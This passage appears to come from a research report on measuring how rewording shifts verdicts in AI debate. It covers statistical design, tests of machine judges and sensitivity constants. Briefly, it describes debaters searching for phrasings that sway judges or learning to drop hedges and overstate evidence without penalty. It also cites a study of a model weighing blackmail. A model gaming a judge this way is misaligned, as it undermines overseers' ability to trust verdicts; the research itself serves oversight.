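In a rewording experiment, hedging might pass that test, because a writer can hedge a sentence and cut words elsewhere to keep its length constant. Reading level would fail if word length were one of the confounding features, because standard reading-level formulas use word length. Readers might also disagree about whether "a third, as far as the paper reports" is a hedge or just precise. For such cases, Imai and Nakamura offer an extension that treats the reader's perception as the cause and uses the actual wording to estimate its effect.

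Their simulations used at least 1,000 texts, so the method does not suit sixteen versions of one caffeine objection. It could help in a large study with hundreds of arguments, where there are too many unwanted differences to remove by hand. Their most direct test of separability is to change only the feature of interest, collect new responses and see whether the estimate stays the same. A set of carefully edited arguments supplies the texts for that test.

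### Why one version of each edit is not enough

Suppose 1,000 judges read the original caffeine objection, another 1,000 read a version with some words replaced by synonyms, and the verdicts differ by five points. This result applies to that version, but a different choice of synonyms might not have changed the verdicts. To draw conclusions about synonyms in general, the experimenters have to treat the versions, like the judges, as a sample from a larger population.

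Let σ be the standard deviation of the true verdict probabilities across possible versions of one kind. If *n* judges are divided equally among *m* versions, with each judge reading one, the standard error of their average verdict probability *p* is approximately

√(σ²/*m* + *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

With σ = 4 percentage points, *p* = 0.5 and 1,000 judges, one version gives √(0.0016 + 0.00025), or 4.3 points. Sixteen versions give √(0.0001 + 0.00025), or 1.9 points, with the same number of judges:

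| Versions | Standard error, 1,000 judges | Standard error, 10,000 judges |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3 points | 4.0 points |
| 4 | 2.5 points | 2.1 points |
| 16 | 1.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 64 | 1.7 points | 0.7 points |

With a single version, using ten times as many judges barely reduces the standard error, because almost all the uncertainty comes from the choice of version. These figures are for the edited versions alone. Comparing those versions with an original read by another 1,000 judges raises the standard error to 4.6 points for one version and 2.4 for sixteen.

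An analysis that ignores variation between versions can produce many false positives. Suppose synonyms have no effect on average, but the effects of individual versions vary with a standard deviation of 4 points. Experimenters who test one version with 1,000 judges per text, and treat the judges as the only source of error, will find a "significant" effect of synonyms about 34% of the time instead of 5%. With 10,000 judges per text, the figure rises to about 73%. The larger experiment measures the effect of that one version more precisely, so the experimenters are more likely to mistake it for an effect of synonyms in general.

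The psychologist Herbert Clark named this error in *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (1973), a critique of the statistics in psychological research on language. A researcher who tests memory with a list of words usually wants a conclusion that also holds for other words, but the standard analysis treats the list as fixed, so its results generalise only to other people. Forster and Dickinson simulated such experiments in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* and found that, in extreme cases, the false positive rate was at least ten times the intended rate.

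The warning had little effect for decades. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012), in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*, found that researchers still seldom accounted for the sampling of materials, such as the photographs in studies of prejudice. Their solution is a mixed model, a regression that estimates the variation among people and the variation among materials together. The same three authors set out models for a range of designs in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (2017). For yes-or-no verdicts in a rewording experiment, a model along these lines would be

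log odds of "yes" = *a* + *b* × *c* + judge + argument + (argument × *c*) + version,

where *c* is 0 for an original and 1 for an edit, and *b* is the average effect of editing. The judge term represents how lenient a judge is, and the argument term how convincing an argument is. The product term allows some arguments to respond to editing more than others, while the version term represents the peculiarities of one wording.

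Treating a version as fixed is right if the experimenters care only about that wording, as when they audit a particular debate. Otherwise, the variation between versions is worth reporting. If the shifts follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation (σ) of 4 points, about one version in twenty moves verdicts by more than eight points in either direction, and a debater could search for those versions.

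The same reasoning applies to repeating a study. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* recommends drawing new materials as well as new participants, and often more materials than the original study used. Other researchers should therefore generate new texts with the same procedure, not just reuse the published ones.

### Which models should write and check the versions

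Sixteen versions from one model sample only that model's writing. Suppose differences between models account for a quarter of the variance behind the four-point standard deviation, and differences between versions from the same model account for the rest. With 1,000 judges, the standard error is then 2.7 points for sixteen versions from one model and 2.1 points for four versions from each of four models. Adding models does not remove habits that all the models share, such as those Abdulhai and colleagues found, so the set should also include some versions written by people.

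A model trained to debate may write differently from all of these models, because it has had thousands of chances to learn which phrasings win. An ordinary model is asked only to paraphrase, not to win, so its paraphrases probably understate how far a trained debater could move a verdict. If a trained debater is available, the experimenters should have it generate several speeches that make the same points and put them through the same checks for meaning.

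*Thought Branches* (2025) offers some indirect evidence that the source of a text matters. Its experiments replaced sentences in a language model's written reasoning as the model decided whether to commit blackmail or report wrongdoing. Replacements written by hand or by another model had little effect on the decision. New sentences that the model itself generated at the same point changed its plans more often, apparently because they fitted the surrounding reasoning better. A phrase from another source could similarly seem out of place in a debater's speech, though the analogy is loose because people reading a debate are not continuing their own train of thought.

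The model that checks the candidates should come from a different family than the one that wrote them. In *Corporate Earnings Calls and Analyst Beliefs* (2025), a second instance of the model that rewrote company transcripts checked whether the rewrites kept the economic message. A model that fails to detect that "as is well known" adds a claim when writing the phrase may also fail to detect it when checking. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) acknowledges a related risk, that Claude Opus 4.7 might have preferred its own style when it scored answers that included its own.

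If a machine judge gives the verdicts, it should come from a third model family, as in the procedure of Chen, Chen and colleagues. Otherwise the judge might favour text that resembles its own, and the experimenters would mistake this for sensitivity to the edit. Human judges remove that risk, but the checking model may still be too lenient or too strict. People should therefore review all the candidates that the checker passed and a random sample of those it rejected. A checker that rejects every unusual phrasing would leave only bland paraphrases, and judges would appear more stable than they are.

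## Tests of machine judges

Testing a language model for sensitivity to wording is far cheaper than testing people. Three studies from 2026 have done so. One reworded the question put to the judge, another reworded a passage the judge had to assess, and the third edited scientific claims so that the correct verdict either stayed the same or changed. What gets reworded matters for debate because developers write the judge's question and can keep it fixed, while debaters write the arguments and can choose whatever phrasing wins.

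### Rewording the question

In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) measured how often a machine judge changes its verdict when the same request is worded differently. They assembled 880 items for four tasks and wrote five wordings of the question for each task. One wording of the factuality question begins "Is this statement factually correct?" and another begins "Fact-check the statement below." They tested 25 judges from eight vendors. Each item came with two of the five wordings, and each judge answered each wording twice.

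Their main measure is a loss of agreement:

loss = agreement between identical readings − agreement between the two wordings.

When Claude Haiku 4.5 rated the coherence of summaries, it gave the same rating on 99.8% of identical repeats but only 79.2% of reworded ones, a drop of 20.6 percentage points. For yes-or-no verdicts, this drop is the excess flip rate, which is how much more often the verdict changes between wordings A and B than between repeats of the same wording. The order A, A, B, B measures it by including a repeat of each wording.

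| Task | Possible verdicts | Judges | Average loss | Standard error, grouped by vendor | Reliably above 0.02? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence of a summary | 1 to 5 | 19 | 0.181 | 0.026 | Yes |
| Accuracy of a statement | Yes or no | 24 | 0.057 | 0.012 | Yes |
| Preference between two responses | A or B | 20 | 0.045 | 0.012 | No |
| Relevance of two passages | A or B | 24 | 0.034 | 0.010 | No |

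All four losses differ significantly from zero, but that is weak evidence because the expected loss is positive whenever two wordings produce even slightly different answers, so a large enough study will always detect a loss. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore tested whether each loss exceeds 0.02, the smallest loss they consider important in practice. They chose that threshold after seeing the first judge's results. With a threshold of 0.05, only coherence would have passed.

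Only coherence and factuality pass the 0.02 threshold when the researchers group judges by vendor. All four tasks pass if every judge counts as independent, but this makes the averages look 1.4 to 1.6 times as precise as they are, because models from the same vendor, such as the three sizes of Qwen3, are not separate pieces of evidence. The averages are still more reliable than the individual results, since 36 of the 87 results behind them come from too few items to detect an effect of the size they report.

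Most of the large loss on coherence comes from its five-point scale, which gives a judge more ratings to switch between. When Bellibatlu and colleagues reduced the ratings to "high" (4 or 5) and "low" (1 to 3), the loss fell from 0.181 to 0.074. Debate verdicts usually have two options, so losses of about 0.03 to 0.07 are a better guide to them than 0.181. However, a two-way verdict can miss a large drop in confidence, because a judge that still answers "yes" counts as stable.

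### Why low repeat agreement hides sensitivity

Bellibatlu and colleagues do not interpret a result when the judge agrees with itself on less than 90% of identical repeats. This rule excludes 11 of 98 results, six of them on coherence. A judge that often contradicts itself on identical text has less agreement to lose when the text changes, so the drop in agreement can be small even if the judge is sensitive to wording.

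The researchers demonstrated the problem by running Claude Haiku 4.5 a second way, through an agent harness, which is software that manages a model's work on longer tasks. The harness sent the items in batches of fifty, and the researchers could not set the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. On coherence, repeat agreement fell from 99.8% to 68.4%, and agreement between wordings fell from 79.2% to 56.0%. The loss, which is the difference between the two, therefore shrank from 0.206 to 0.124. Haiku had become less consistent on both identical and reworded text, but the smaller loss made it look more stable.

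A large loss with low repeat agreement can also have little to do with judgement. On relevance, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a loss of 0.158 and repeat agreement of only 78.9%. The passages came from medical research on COVID-19, and Sonnet declined to answer 24.7% of the time. The scoring program also couldn't read 32.7% of its answers under one wording and 12.2% under the other. The researchers count unreadable answers as disagreement, so much of the apparent sensitivity came from differences in how the model formatted its replies.

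### Are the questions equivalent?

No person or model independently scored whether the paired questions in the current version of JudgeSense mean the same thing. A program checked that both questions in each of the 40 pairs ask for the same set of answers and that "yes" never changes its meaning, but it could not check whether a careful reader would consider them the same question. Bellibatlu and colleagues say that they assume the paired questions are equivalent, and they publish all the wordings.

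Most of the pairs look harmless, but one preference question uses the word "better" and another uses "stronger", which a judge could reasonably take to mean more forceful. Some of the measured loss may therefore come from reasonable changes of verdict. The results also apply only to these five wordings per task, which the researchers treat as a fixed set rather than a sample of all possible wordings.

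The judges are mostly small and mid-sized models, and none are from OpenAI. Size did not predict stability among the three Qwen3 models, but that comparison is too narrow to show how the largest models would behave.

### Design errors that looked like findings

The first version of JudgeSense tested nine judges and produced very different numbers, but Bellibatlu and colleagues have since withdrawn its data. Anyone planning a rewording experiment can learn from that version's mistakes, because one made judges look perfectly stable and another made them look severely sensitive to wording.

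On the preference task, eight of the nine judges chose option A for every pair under every wording, and on relevance all nine did. These judges' verdicts agreed 100% across wordings, but the result was uninformative because option A always appeared first. The judges may have picked the first option without weighing either one, or option A may have been better more often than chance, and the researchers could not tell which. The current version shows each pair in both orders, and judges now choose the first option about half the time, with medians of 51.8% on relevance and 50.4% on preference.

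The factuality task had the opposite problem. In four of its five questions, "yes" meant that the response was correct, but in the fifth it meant that the response contained errors. A consistent judge therefore gave the fifth question the opposite answer, and the scoring counted this as a flip. The same mistake in the caffeine example would be to count "yes" to "Does this study have a clear flaw?" and "no" to "Is this study free of clear flaws?" as a flip.

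Eight of the nine judges had a flip rate of about 37% on this task. After the researchers corrected for the reversed question, all eight flip rates fell to zero. The uniform rate had pointed to a problem in the questions, because models of different sizes from different companies are unlikely to be equally sensitive to wording.

Bellibatlu and colleagues made further mistakes while rebuilding the benchmark that none of their checks at the time caught. In one case, the program assigned questions to items in step with the alternation of true and false statements, so for two of the wordings, three quarters of the items had the same correct answer. A judge that answered "yes" to everything would have seemed far more accurate with one wording than with another, even though it ignored the wording.

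They found such mistakes by calculating the scores of simple rules that require no understanding of the text. On the current items, always choosing the first option scores exactly 50%, and choosing the longer text scores 48.2% on relevance and 50.8% on preference. Experimenters who work with people could run the same check on their materials before recruiting anyone.

### Rewording the reasoning under judgement

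The paraphrase test in *Auditing Failure Attribution* is closer to debate because it rewords text the judge has to evaluate. Each record is a 30-step log of an AI agent doing household chores in a text-based game, with one inserted error. The judge has to name the faulty step. In one record, the agent is supposed to put a cellphone in a desk, but it argues that a CD is much the same thing and picks that up instead.

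A language model rewrote the agent's reasoning at the faulty step in 285 records. As a control, it separately rewrote the reasoning at the preceding step. GPT-4.1 identified the faulty step in 61.1% of the original records and Claude Sonnet 5 in 58.6%.

| Judge | Reworded step | Change in accuracy, points (95% interval) | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Answers that changed in any way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
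| GPT-4.1 | Faulty step | +1.40 (−2.15 to +4.91) | 12 | 16 | 44 |
| GPT-4.1 | Step before | −1.75 (−5.45 to +1.77) | 15 | 10 | 37 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Faulty step | +0.35 (−2.70 to +3.50) | 10 | 11 | 46 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Step before | −0.35 (−3.64 to +3.00) | 11 | 10 | 46 |

None of the changes in accuracy is statistically significant. For the faulty step, the intervals rule out a fall of more than about three points or a rise of more than about five. This is good evidence that the rewording did not make either judge much better or worse at finding errors.

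A small change in accuracy is weak evidence that the verdicts stayed the same. Like a verdict shift, it is a net figure, so flips in opposite directions cancel out. GPT-4.1 gained 1.4 points because 16 answers went from wrong to right and 12 went from right to wrong. Another 16 moved from one wrong step to a different one, so 44 of 285 answers changed in total, a flip rate of 15.4%. For Claude Sonnet 5, the rate was 16.1%. A debate judge whose errors cancel out on average can still give the win to the wrong side in a particular case.

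The control suggests that the wording of the faulty step had little special effect. Rewording the step before it, where the agent had done nothing wrong, changed almost as many answers. Some of these changes may be reactions to wording anywhere in the log, and others may have occurred even if the log had stayed the same. Separating the two would require a repeat baseline, in which the judge reads the same log again, and the table doesn't include one.

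Both judges ran at temperature zero, the setting that should make answers least random, but a repeat baseline is still needed. When Chen, Chen and colleagues tested how machine judges respond to edited scientific claims, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same item the same grade only 41% of the time at temperature zero, while other judges almost always repeated their grades.

Another edit in *Auditing Failure Attribution* shows that a small change in accuracy can hide many changed answers. The researchers added a neutral sentence, which stated only that the log continued, to every step after the error. The accuracy of a third judge, OpenAI's o3, rose by 4.5 percentage points, but 88 of its 311 answers changed. Of these, 33 went from wrong to right, 19 from right to wrong, and 36 from one wrong step to another.

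A judge can also pass a paraphrase test while relying on an irrelevant cue. The researchers trained two small Qwen models on the correct answers to other records from the same benchmark. Both models then identified the faulty step in 99.6% of the 285 records, before and after the rewording. They had learned to rely on where the agent's written reasoning stops, which is at the error only because of how the logs were made. When the researchers added harmless reasoning to the later steps, accuracy over all 311 records fell from 99.7% to 0.6% for the smaller model and to 68.8% for the larger one. Before training, the same addition lowered the larger model's accuracy by only 4.5 points. Both trained judges would have appeared almost perfectly stable in a paraphrase test because rewording the faulty step left the cue in place.

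### Edits that should change the verdict

Testing whether a judge responds to meaning also requires edits that should change its verdict. Chen, Chen and colleagues used both kinds of edit to test seven machine judges, which had to decide whether a scientific claim went beyond its evidence. They used 96 edits that kept the meaning but changed the formatting, clause order or formality, and 246 that changed the meaning so that the claim overreached.

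On average, the judges kept their verdicts on 94.5% of the edits that preserved meaning, but changed them on only 31.9% of the edits that altered meaning and should have changed the verdict.

These judges would have scored high on a test that used only the first kind of edit. A judge that answered "no flaw" to everything would have scored even higher, since it keeps its verdict on 100% of meaning-preserving edits. The second kind of edit exposes such a judge because its verdict never changes on those edits either. A judge that reversed its verdict after every edit would have perfect sensitivity and no stability.

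Llama 4 Scout came closest to never changing its verdict. It kept its verdict on 97.9% of meaning-preserving edits and changed it on 9.3% of meaning-changing ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 was less stable, keeping its verdict on 91.7% of meaning-preserving edits, but it changed its verdict on 56.1% of the edits that called for a change. Experimenters who picked a debate judge by stability alone would pick Scout, whose verdict would usually stay the same when a debater overstated the evidence.

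The 94.5% stability figure depends on the cut-offs that Chen, Chen and colleagues used to turn each judge's graded scores into verdicts. They compared the judges at cut-offs that kept stability at 90% or higher, so that no judge could appear sensitive merely by changing its verdict often. With different cut-offs, the judges could have detected more of the changes in meaning but would also have reacted to more harmless edits.

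The stability figure also excludes edits that change length. The researchers planned to test two kinds but dropped both because the people who checked them could not agree reliably on whether the meaning stayed the same. The result therefore does not show that these judges resist longer text, which the critic exploited when Kenton and colleagues trained it with no word limit.

### Scope and strength

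Two types of edit changed the meaning. Scope edits widened what a claim covers, for example from one river basin to all basins. Strength edits made the claim more certain or emphatic without widening it, for example by deleting "may". The table gives the average share of verdicts that changed after each type of edit and after the meaning-preserving edits.

| Edit | Type | Items | Verdicts that changed |
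|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger quantifier, such as "all" for "some" | Scope | 31 | 44.5% |
| Extension to a neighbouring field | Scope | 25 | 44.5% |
| Single observation stated as a general fact | Scope | 26 | 35.8% |
| Wider population | Scope | 34 | 29.9% |
| Condition removed | Strength | 33 | 37.9% |
| Intensifier added, such as "substantially" | Strength | 49 | 23.5% |
| Hedge removed | Strength | 48 | 21.0% |
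| Clauses reordered | Meaning-preserving | 22 | 8.4% |
| More formal language | Meaning-preserving | 54 | 5.3% |
| Formatting changed | Meaning-preserving | 20 | 2.9% |

The judges changed their verdicts on 38.3% of scope edits and 26.2% of strength edits, a difference of 12.1 points (interval 5.2 to 18.9). All seven judges changed their verdicts more often on scope edits, though for one the difference was only 0.3 points. Edit size does not explain the difference, because the typical change in length was almost the same for both types (5.0% and 5.3%).

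Whether an edit changes scope or strength only roughly predicts whether judges miss it. Judges noticed the removal of a condition, a strength edit, more often than they noticed two of the four scope edits. Chen, Chen and colleagues also report that a different grouping, which they devised after seeing the data, explains more of the variation between kinds of edit.

The result for hedges matters most for debate, because a debater can easily delete a "may" or an "appears to". These judges failed to change their verdict after such a deletion about four times in five. A debater rewarded by a similar judge could learn that it is seldom penalized for overstating its evidence this way.

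### Machine judges as stand-ins for people

When a language model judges the debate, as in the training runs of Kenton and colleagues, tests of machine judges provide direct evidence about the kind of judge being used. Applying the results to human judges requires further assumptions.

Experimenters can reset a machine judge between readings, which is its main practical advantage over a human judge. If each reading starts afresh, the judge has no record of its earlier verdict to stay consistent with, and no earlier versions to reveal that the experiment is about phrasing. The same judge can therefore read every version of an argument, and experimenters can count how often its verdict changes without the carryover that affects people.

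The reset happens only if the experimenters arrange it. In the harness test of Claude Haiku 4.5, Bellibatlu and colleagues put fifty items in each batch, and the judge became much less consistent. They do not know why. The batches might have let one item affect the next, but the researchers could also no longer control the temperature setting.

Resetting a model between trials also makes its repeat baseline a poor substitute for a human one. A model at temperature zero may repeat its verdict because it performs nearly the same calculation again, while a person may repeat a verdict from memory, or change it because of tiredness or second thoughts. Subtracting a machine's repeat baseline from a human flip rate would therefore not remove the right kind of noise.

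Models are also a poor substitute for a sample of people. In JudgeSense's factuality results, 24 judges provide roughly as much information as 9 to 12 independent ones, by a simple calculation from how much the standard errors change when judges are grouped by vendor. Adding more models from the same companies would help little, and the models on sale are not a random sample of any population. People share biases too, but experimenters can recruit strangers at random from a defined population and measure how much they differ.

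An intermediate version of JudgeSense concluded that the task matters more than the choice of judge, but it had tested only three judges, all from Anthropic, that resembled one another. With 25 judges, the loss on coherence ranged from 0.062 for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 0.332 for a small Llama model, and Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew the conclusion.

Carro and colleagues found that people corrected their judgements through debate while weaker AI models did not. If people and models respond differently to whole arguments, they may also respond differently to phrasing.

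In the study by Chen, Chen and colleagues, three people labelled the edits that the researchers later used to test the machine judges. At least two of the three recognised the intended change in 130 of 144 strength edits and 116 of 144 scope edits. On these numbers alone, people seem far more sensitive than the machines, and they did not share the machines' particular weakness on strength edits.

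But the people had an easier task. They saw the two sentences side by side and said which one, if either, claimed more than the evidence supported, whereas the machine judges graded sentences. The researchers then kept only the edits that most of the people had recognised, which guaranteed a human score of 100% on the final set. Someone who reads a single version in the middle of a debate might overlook a missing "may" as often as a model does.

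A fair comparison would give people and machines the same question about the same 342 items, with each person reading only one version of a given claim. Experimenters could then check whether the edits that move machine verdicts most also move human verdicts most. If so, even if the shifts differed in size between people and machines, experimenters could use machine judges to screen thousands of candidate edits and run the expensive experiment with people on only the most promising ones. Otherwise, this screening would discard some of the phrasings that influence people most.

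## Estimating verdict movement per unit of edit

A five-point shift in a verdict is more alarming if the edit replaced one word than if it rewrote the whole speech, so results from different tests are hard to compare when their edits differ in size. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) scored the stability of five machine judges on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance-level agreement. Rephrasing lowered the average score by 0.49 to 0.64 on four questions about the quality of a dialogue, but by only 0.20 on whether an answer was grounded. The judges may be steadier about groundedness, or the rephrasings may have been milder.

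A sensitivity constant, the verdict shift per unit of edit size, would put such results on one scale. Experimenters can estimate it as an average or a worst case.

### The average slope and the largest ratio

For each pair of versions of the same argument, let *d* be the edit size and *s* the verdict shift, written as a fraction so that five points is 0.05. The two forms of the constant are

average slope = Σ(*d* × *s*) / Σ*d*², and largest ratio = largest value of |*s*| / *d* over all pairs.

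The average slope estimates how far verdicts typically move per unit of edit. It is the slope of the best-fitting straight line through the origin. The line must pass through the origin because an edit of size zero should cause no shift.

The largest ratio of verdict movement to edit size is the Lipschitz form of the constant. If it is 0.20, no edit of size 0.10 moves the verdict probability by more than two percentage points. It measures how much a debater could gain by searching for the most effective wording. It differs from the *K* of doubly-efficient debate, which describes how a plan's conclusion responds to changes in people's answers.

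Suppose experimenters test four arguments, each with one edit, and measure edit size as the share of words changed. The numbers are invented:

| Edit size | Verdict shift | Ratio | Standard error of the ratio, 200 judges per version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 point | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 0.10 | 2 points | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 0.20 | 3 points | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 0.40 | 5 points | 0.125 | 0.125 |

The average slope is 0.0285 / 0.2125, or about 0.13, and the largest ratio is 0.20. An edit of size 0.40 would therefore shift the verdict by 5.4 points at the average slope and by 8 points at the largest ratio.

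### Four ways to measure an edit

Both forms depend on how the experimenters measure edit size. Take version 1 of the caffeine objection and a paraphrase of it:

- "A third of the caffeine group stopped taking the pills before the exam, and the analysis excludes their scores."
- "A third of the caffeine group quit the pills before the exam, and the analysis leaves out their scores."

If the paraphrase raises the share of judges who see a flaw by five percentage points, that shift gives four different constants, one for each measure of edit size. The embedding distance and the human rating are invented for this example, and the other two sizes are exact.

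| Measure of edit size | Size of this edit | Shift per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Share of words changed | 4 edits to 19 words, or 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Character edit distance | 22 characters | 0.0023 per character |
| Embedding distance | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Difference rated by people, from 0 to 10 | 1 | 0.05 per rating point |

The share of words changed is the number of replacements, insertions and deletions divided by the number of words in the original. Changing "stopped taking" to "quit" counts as one replacement and one deletion. Because insertions count, the share can exceed 100%.

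Character edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, counts the same three operations on single characters. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) defines a text classifier's Lipschitz constant per character edit. Counting characters suits typos, but it treats a long synonym as a bigger edit than a short one, even though a judge would have no reason to care about the difference in length.

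An embedding is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a text, with similar texts usually close together. Embedding distance may follow meaning better than counting words does, but experimenters should check this on their own materials. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) offers a suitable test, which compares the largest distance that any meaning-preserving edit of a given text produces with the smallest distance that any meaning-changing edit produces. If the second distance is not larger than the first, the embedding places some paraphrase at least as far from the original as an edit that changes the meaning.

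Human ratings probably come closest to what a judge would notice, but they are expensive and vary between raters. Like the people who check meaning, the raters should not be judges in the experiment. They should rate how much the wording differs without considering whether the difference would change their verdict. Otherwise, the experimenters would be dividing one measure of verdict movement by another.

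The choice of measure can also change which of two edits counts as larger. Moving "before the exam" to the front of the sentence takes three deletions and three insertions, so its size is 0.32 by share of words changed, compared with 0.21 for the paraphrase above. But a measure that ignored word order would give the move a size of zero, because it keeps every word. Most people would probably call the move the smaller edit.

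Experimenters should choose a measure of edit size before they collect verdicts and report the constant with its unit. The share of words changed is a sensible default because anyone can reproduce it. Human ratings of the size of a sample of edits would show whether the conclusions depend on the choice of measure.

### Why the largest ratio is usually too large

When about half of judges say "yes" and 200 read each version, the standard error of a verdict shift is √(0.25/200 + 0.25/200), or five percentage points. Dividing this by the edit size gives the standard error of each ratio, shown in the last column of the table of four edits. The ratio for the smallest edit is 0.20 with a standard error of 1.00, so it provides almost no information about the judges. The average slope uses all four pairs, but its standard error is still about 0.11.

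Small edits are the least informative because the same sampling error is divided by a smaller edit size. To reduce the standard error of a ratio to 0.05, the experimenters would need 1,250 judges per version for the edit of size 0.40 and 80,000 for the edit of size 0.05.

Taking the largest ratio makes the problem worse, since the largest is often the one that error inflated most. If wording had no effect on these judges, the largest of the four ratios would still average about 0.90. With 100 edits of size 0.05, the largest ratio would average about 2.7.

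More data can therefore make the estimate worse. *Plausible Inference with a Plausible Lipschitz Constant* (Keslin, Apley and Nelson, 2024) describes the same problem in computer simulations with random output. Sampling more points brings the closest pairs closer together, and the variance of the largest ratio grows without limit.

With some machine judges, researchers can avoid most of this noise by reading the model's probability for each verdict directly. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) recommends using these probabilities, partly because a flip rate misses real changes such as a fall from 0.95 to 0.85. People supply only verdicts, so experimenters have to account for the noise statistically.

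### Fitting one model to every pair

A multilevel logistic model estimates the slope from all the verdicts together:

log odds of "yes" = *a* + judge + argument + (*b* + argument's own slope) × *d* + version,

where *d* is zero for an original. This is the mixed model for rewording experiments, with edit size in place of a variable that only records whether a text was edited. It still treats versions as a random sample, so one odd paraphrase doesn't pass for an effect of edit size.

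The coefficient *b* is the average slope in log odds, and its effect in percentage points depends on the starting probability. A slope of 0.13 in probability near an even split corresponds to a *b* of about 0.54. With that *b*, an edit of size 0.40 would move a verdict probability of 0.50 to 0.55, but one of 0.90 only to 0.92. A single slope in percentage points therefore can't be exact for both close and lopsided verdicts.

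The model also reduces the bias in the maximum, because it pulls uncertain slopes toward the average. If the arguments' true slopes have a mean of 0.13 and a standard deviation of 0.10, an observed ratio of 1.2 from the edit of size 0.05 would give an estimate of about 0.14, because the ratio's standard error is so large. The same ratio from the edit of size 0.40 would give about 0.55. The largest adjusted slope is a safer summary than the largest raw ratio, but the adjustment assumes that slopes follow a bell curve, so it would hide a rare argument on which judges really are extremely sensitive.

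A simpler regression can work if it accounts for related observations. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) regresses the change in a language model's answer probability on a distance and groups the errors by moral dilemma. The distance describes a cue in the prompt rather than the size of an edit, but the same checks would suit a rewording study. Adding length, sentiment and judges' ratings as explanatory variables changed the distance coefficient by 3–19% and never changed its sign. Chen, Chen and colleagues calculated intervals for their edited scientific claims by resampling the original sentences rather than the edits, because several edits shared an original and so were not independent.

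#### Where zero is

An unedited repeat is an edit of size zero, so it shows where the line relating verdict movement to edit size should start. If two random groups read the same original, their verdicts should differ only by chance. A difference larger than chance would explain suggests a fault in the experiment.

The slope for flip rates depends even more on this zero point. Suppose the repeat baseline is 20%, and the flip rates for the four edits are 21%, 22%, 23% and 25%. A line forced through the origin has a slope of 0.84. Subtracting the baseline first reduces the slope to 0.13.

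A flip rate is a poor basis for estimating verdict movement per unit of edit, even after subtracting the average rate at which verdicts flip when each wording is repeated. If the answers are independent, the remaining flip rate scales with the square of the shift in verdict probability, so a straight line is the wrong shape to fit.

Yang and colleagues use paraphrases as a different kind of baseline. They found that DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of medical questions when they changed the patient's gender, and to 14.1% when they paraphrased one sentence instead. The difference was not significant, so the changed answers gave no evidence that the model is especially sensitive to gender. In their main method, a language model paraphrases each prompt until the share of tokens changed is within half a percentage point of the share changed by the targeted edit. If 50 attempts fail, they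 keep the closest paraphrase that changes no larger a share than the targeted edit did.

This comparison would help an experimenter who wants to know whether hedging moves verdicts more than other rewording of the same size. It would be a mistake in a study of rewording in general, because subtracting the effect of paraphrases would remove the effect the study is meant to measure.

#### Signed and absolute shifts

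An average slope of zero doesn't rule out phrasings that would help a debater, because positive and negative shifts can cancel across paraphrases, just as opposite flips cancel across judges.

Using absolute shifts keeps movements in opposite directions from cancelling, but it also keeps noise from cancelling. With a standard error of five points and no true effect, the average absolute shift is about four points at every edit size. A line fitted through the origin to such shifts, at the four edit sizes above, has an average slope of 0.14. This is slightly more than the 0.13 in the example, so with 200 judges per version the experimenters couldn't tell the example's results from noise.

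Signed shifts work well when an edit has a natural direction. Yang and colleagues code two opposite edits as +1 and −1; in debate, these could be adding and removing hedges. General paraphrasing has no such direction, so the experimenters can instead let the spread of the model's version term grow with edit size *d* and report that spread per unit of *d*. This captures movement in both directions and separates it from sampling error.

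Experimenters can also square the shifts before averaging them. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) defines a judge's average sensitivity as the root-mean-square change in its scores over randomly generated neighbouring inputs. For verdict shifts, experimenters can subtract the squared standard error from each squared shift before averaging. In the example, the squared shifts average 0.00098 and the squared standard error is 0.0025, so the subtraction leaves nothing above zero.

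#### Errors in edit size

Random errors in the measured size flatten the average slope. If the errors have a standard deviation η and are unrelated to the true sizes, the expected slope through the origin is roughly

true slope × (average *d*²) / (average *d*² + η²).

For the four sizes above, the average of *d*² is 0.053. If human raters add an error of η = 0.10 to each size, the estimate falls to 84% of the true value, and dividing by 0.84 corrects it. Experimenters can estimate η by having several people rate the same pairs independently, and reduce it by averaging the ratings.

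A program that counts words makes no random errors of this kind. But its count may still differ from whatever aspect of the edit moves judges, and repeating the count would not reveal the difference.

### Estimating the worst case

The largest ratio matters most if a debater is searching for effective phrasings, so it would be useful to estimate it despite the noise. Keslin and colleagues propose finding the smallest Lipschitz constant that fits the data. Applied to verdicts, their method allows each version's true verdict probability to differ from the observed share. The total difference, measured in standard errors, can be no larger than chance would plausibly produce, and the method finds the smallest constant possible within that limit.

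The estimate for the example is zero, because making every edit's verdict probability equal to its original's takes adjustments totaling about 3.1 standard errors across the eight versions, less than the 6.4 that chance alone would produce on average. If the method allows no adjustment, it returns the largest raw ratio.

The result is a lower confidence bound, so it can show that judges have at least a certain sensitivity to rewording, but not that they are steady. *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (Keslin, 2026) explains that nobody can estimate an upper bound without sampling every point, because the function might be steeper somewhere untested. The lower bound approaches the true constant as sampling covers the whole space, but ordinary paraphrases don't cover it because they leave out phrasings that a trained debater might find.

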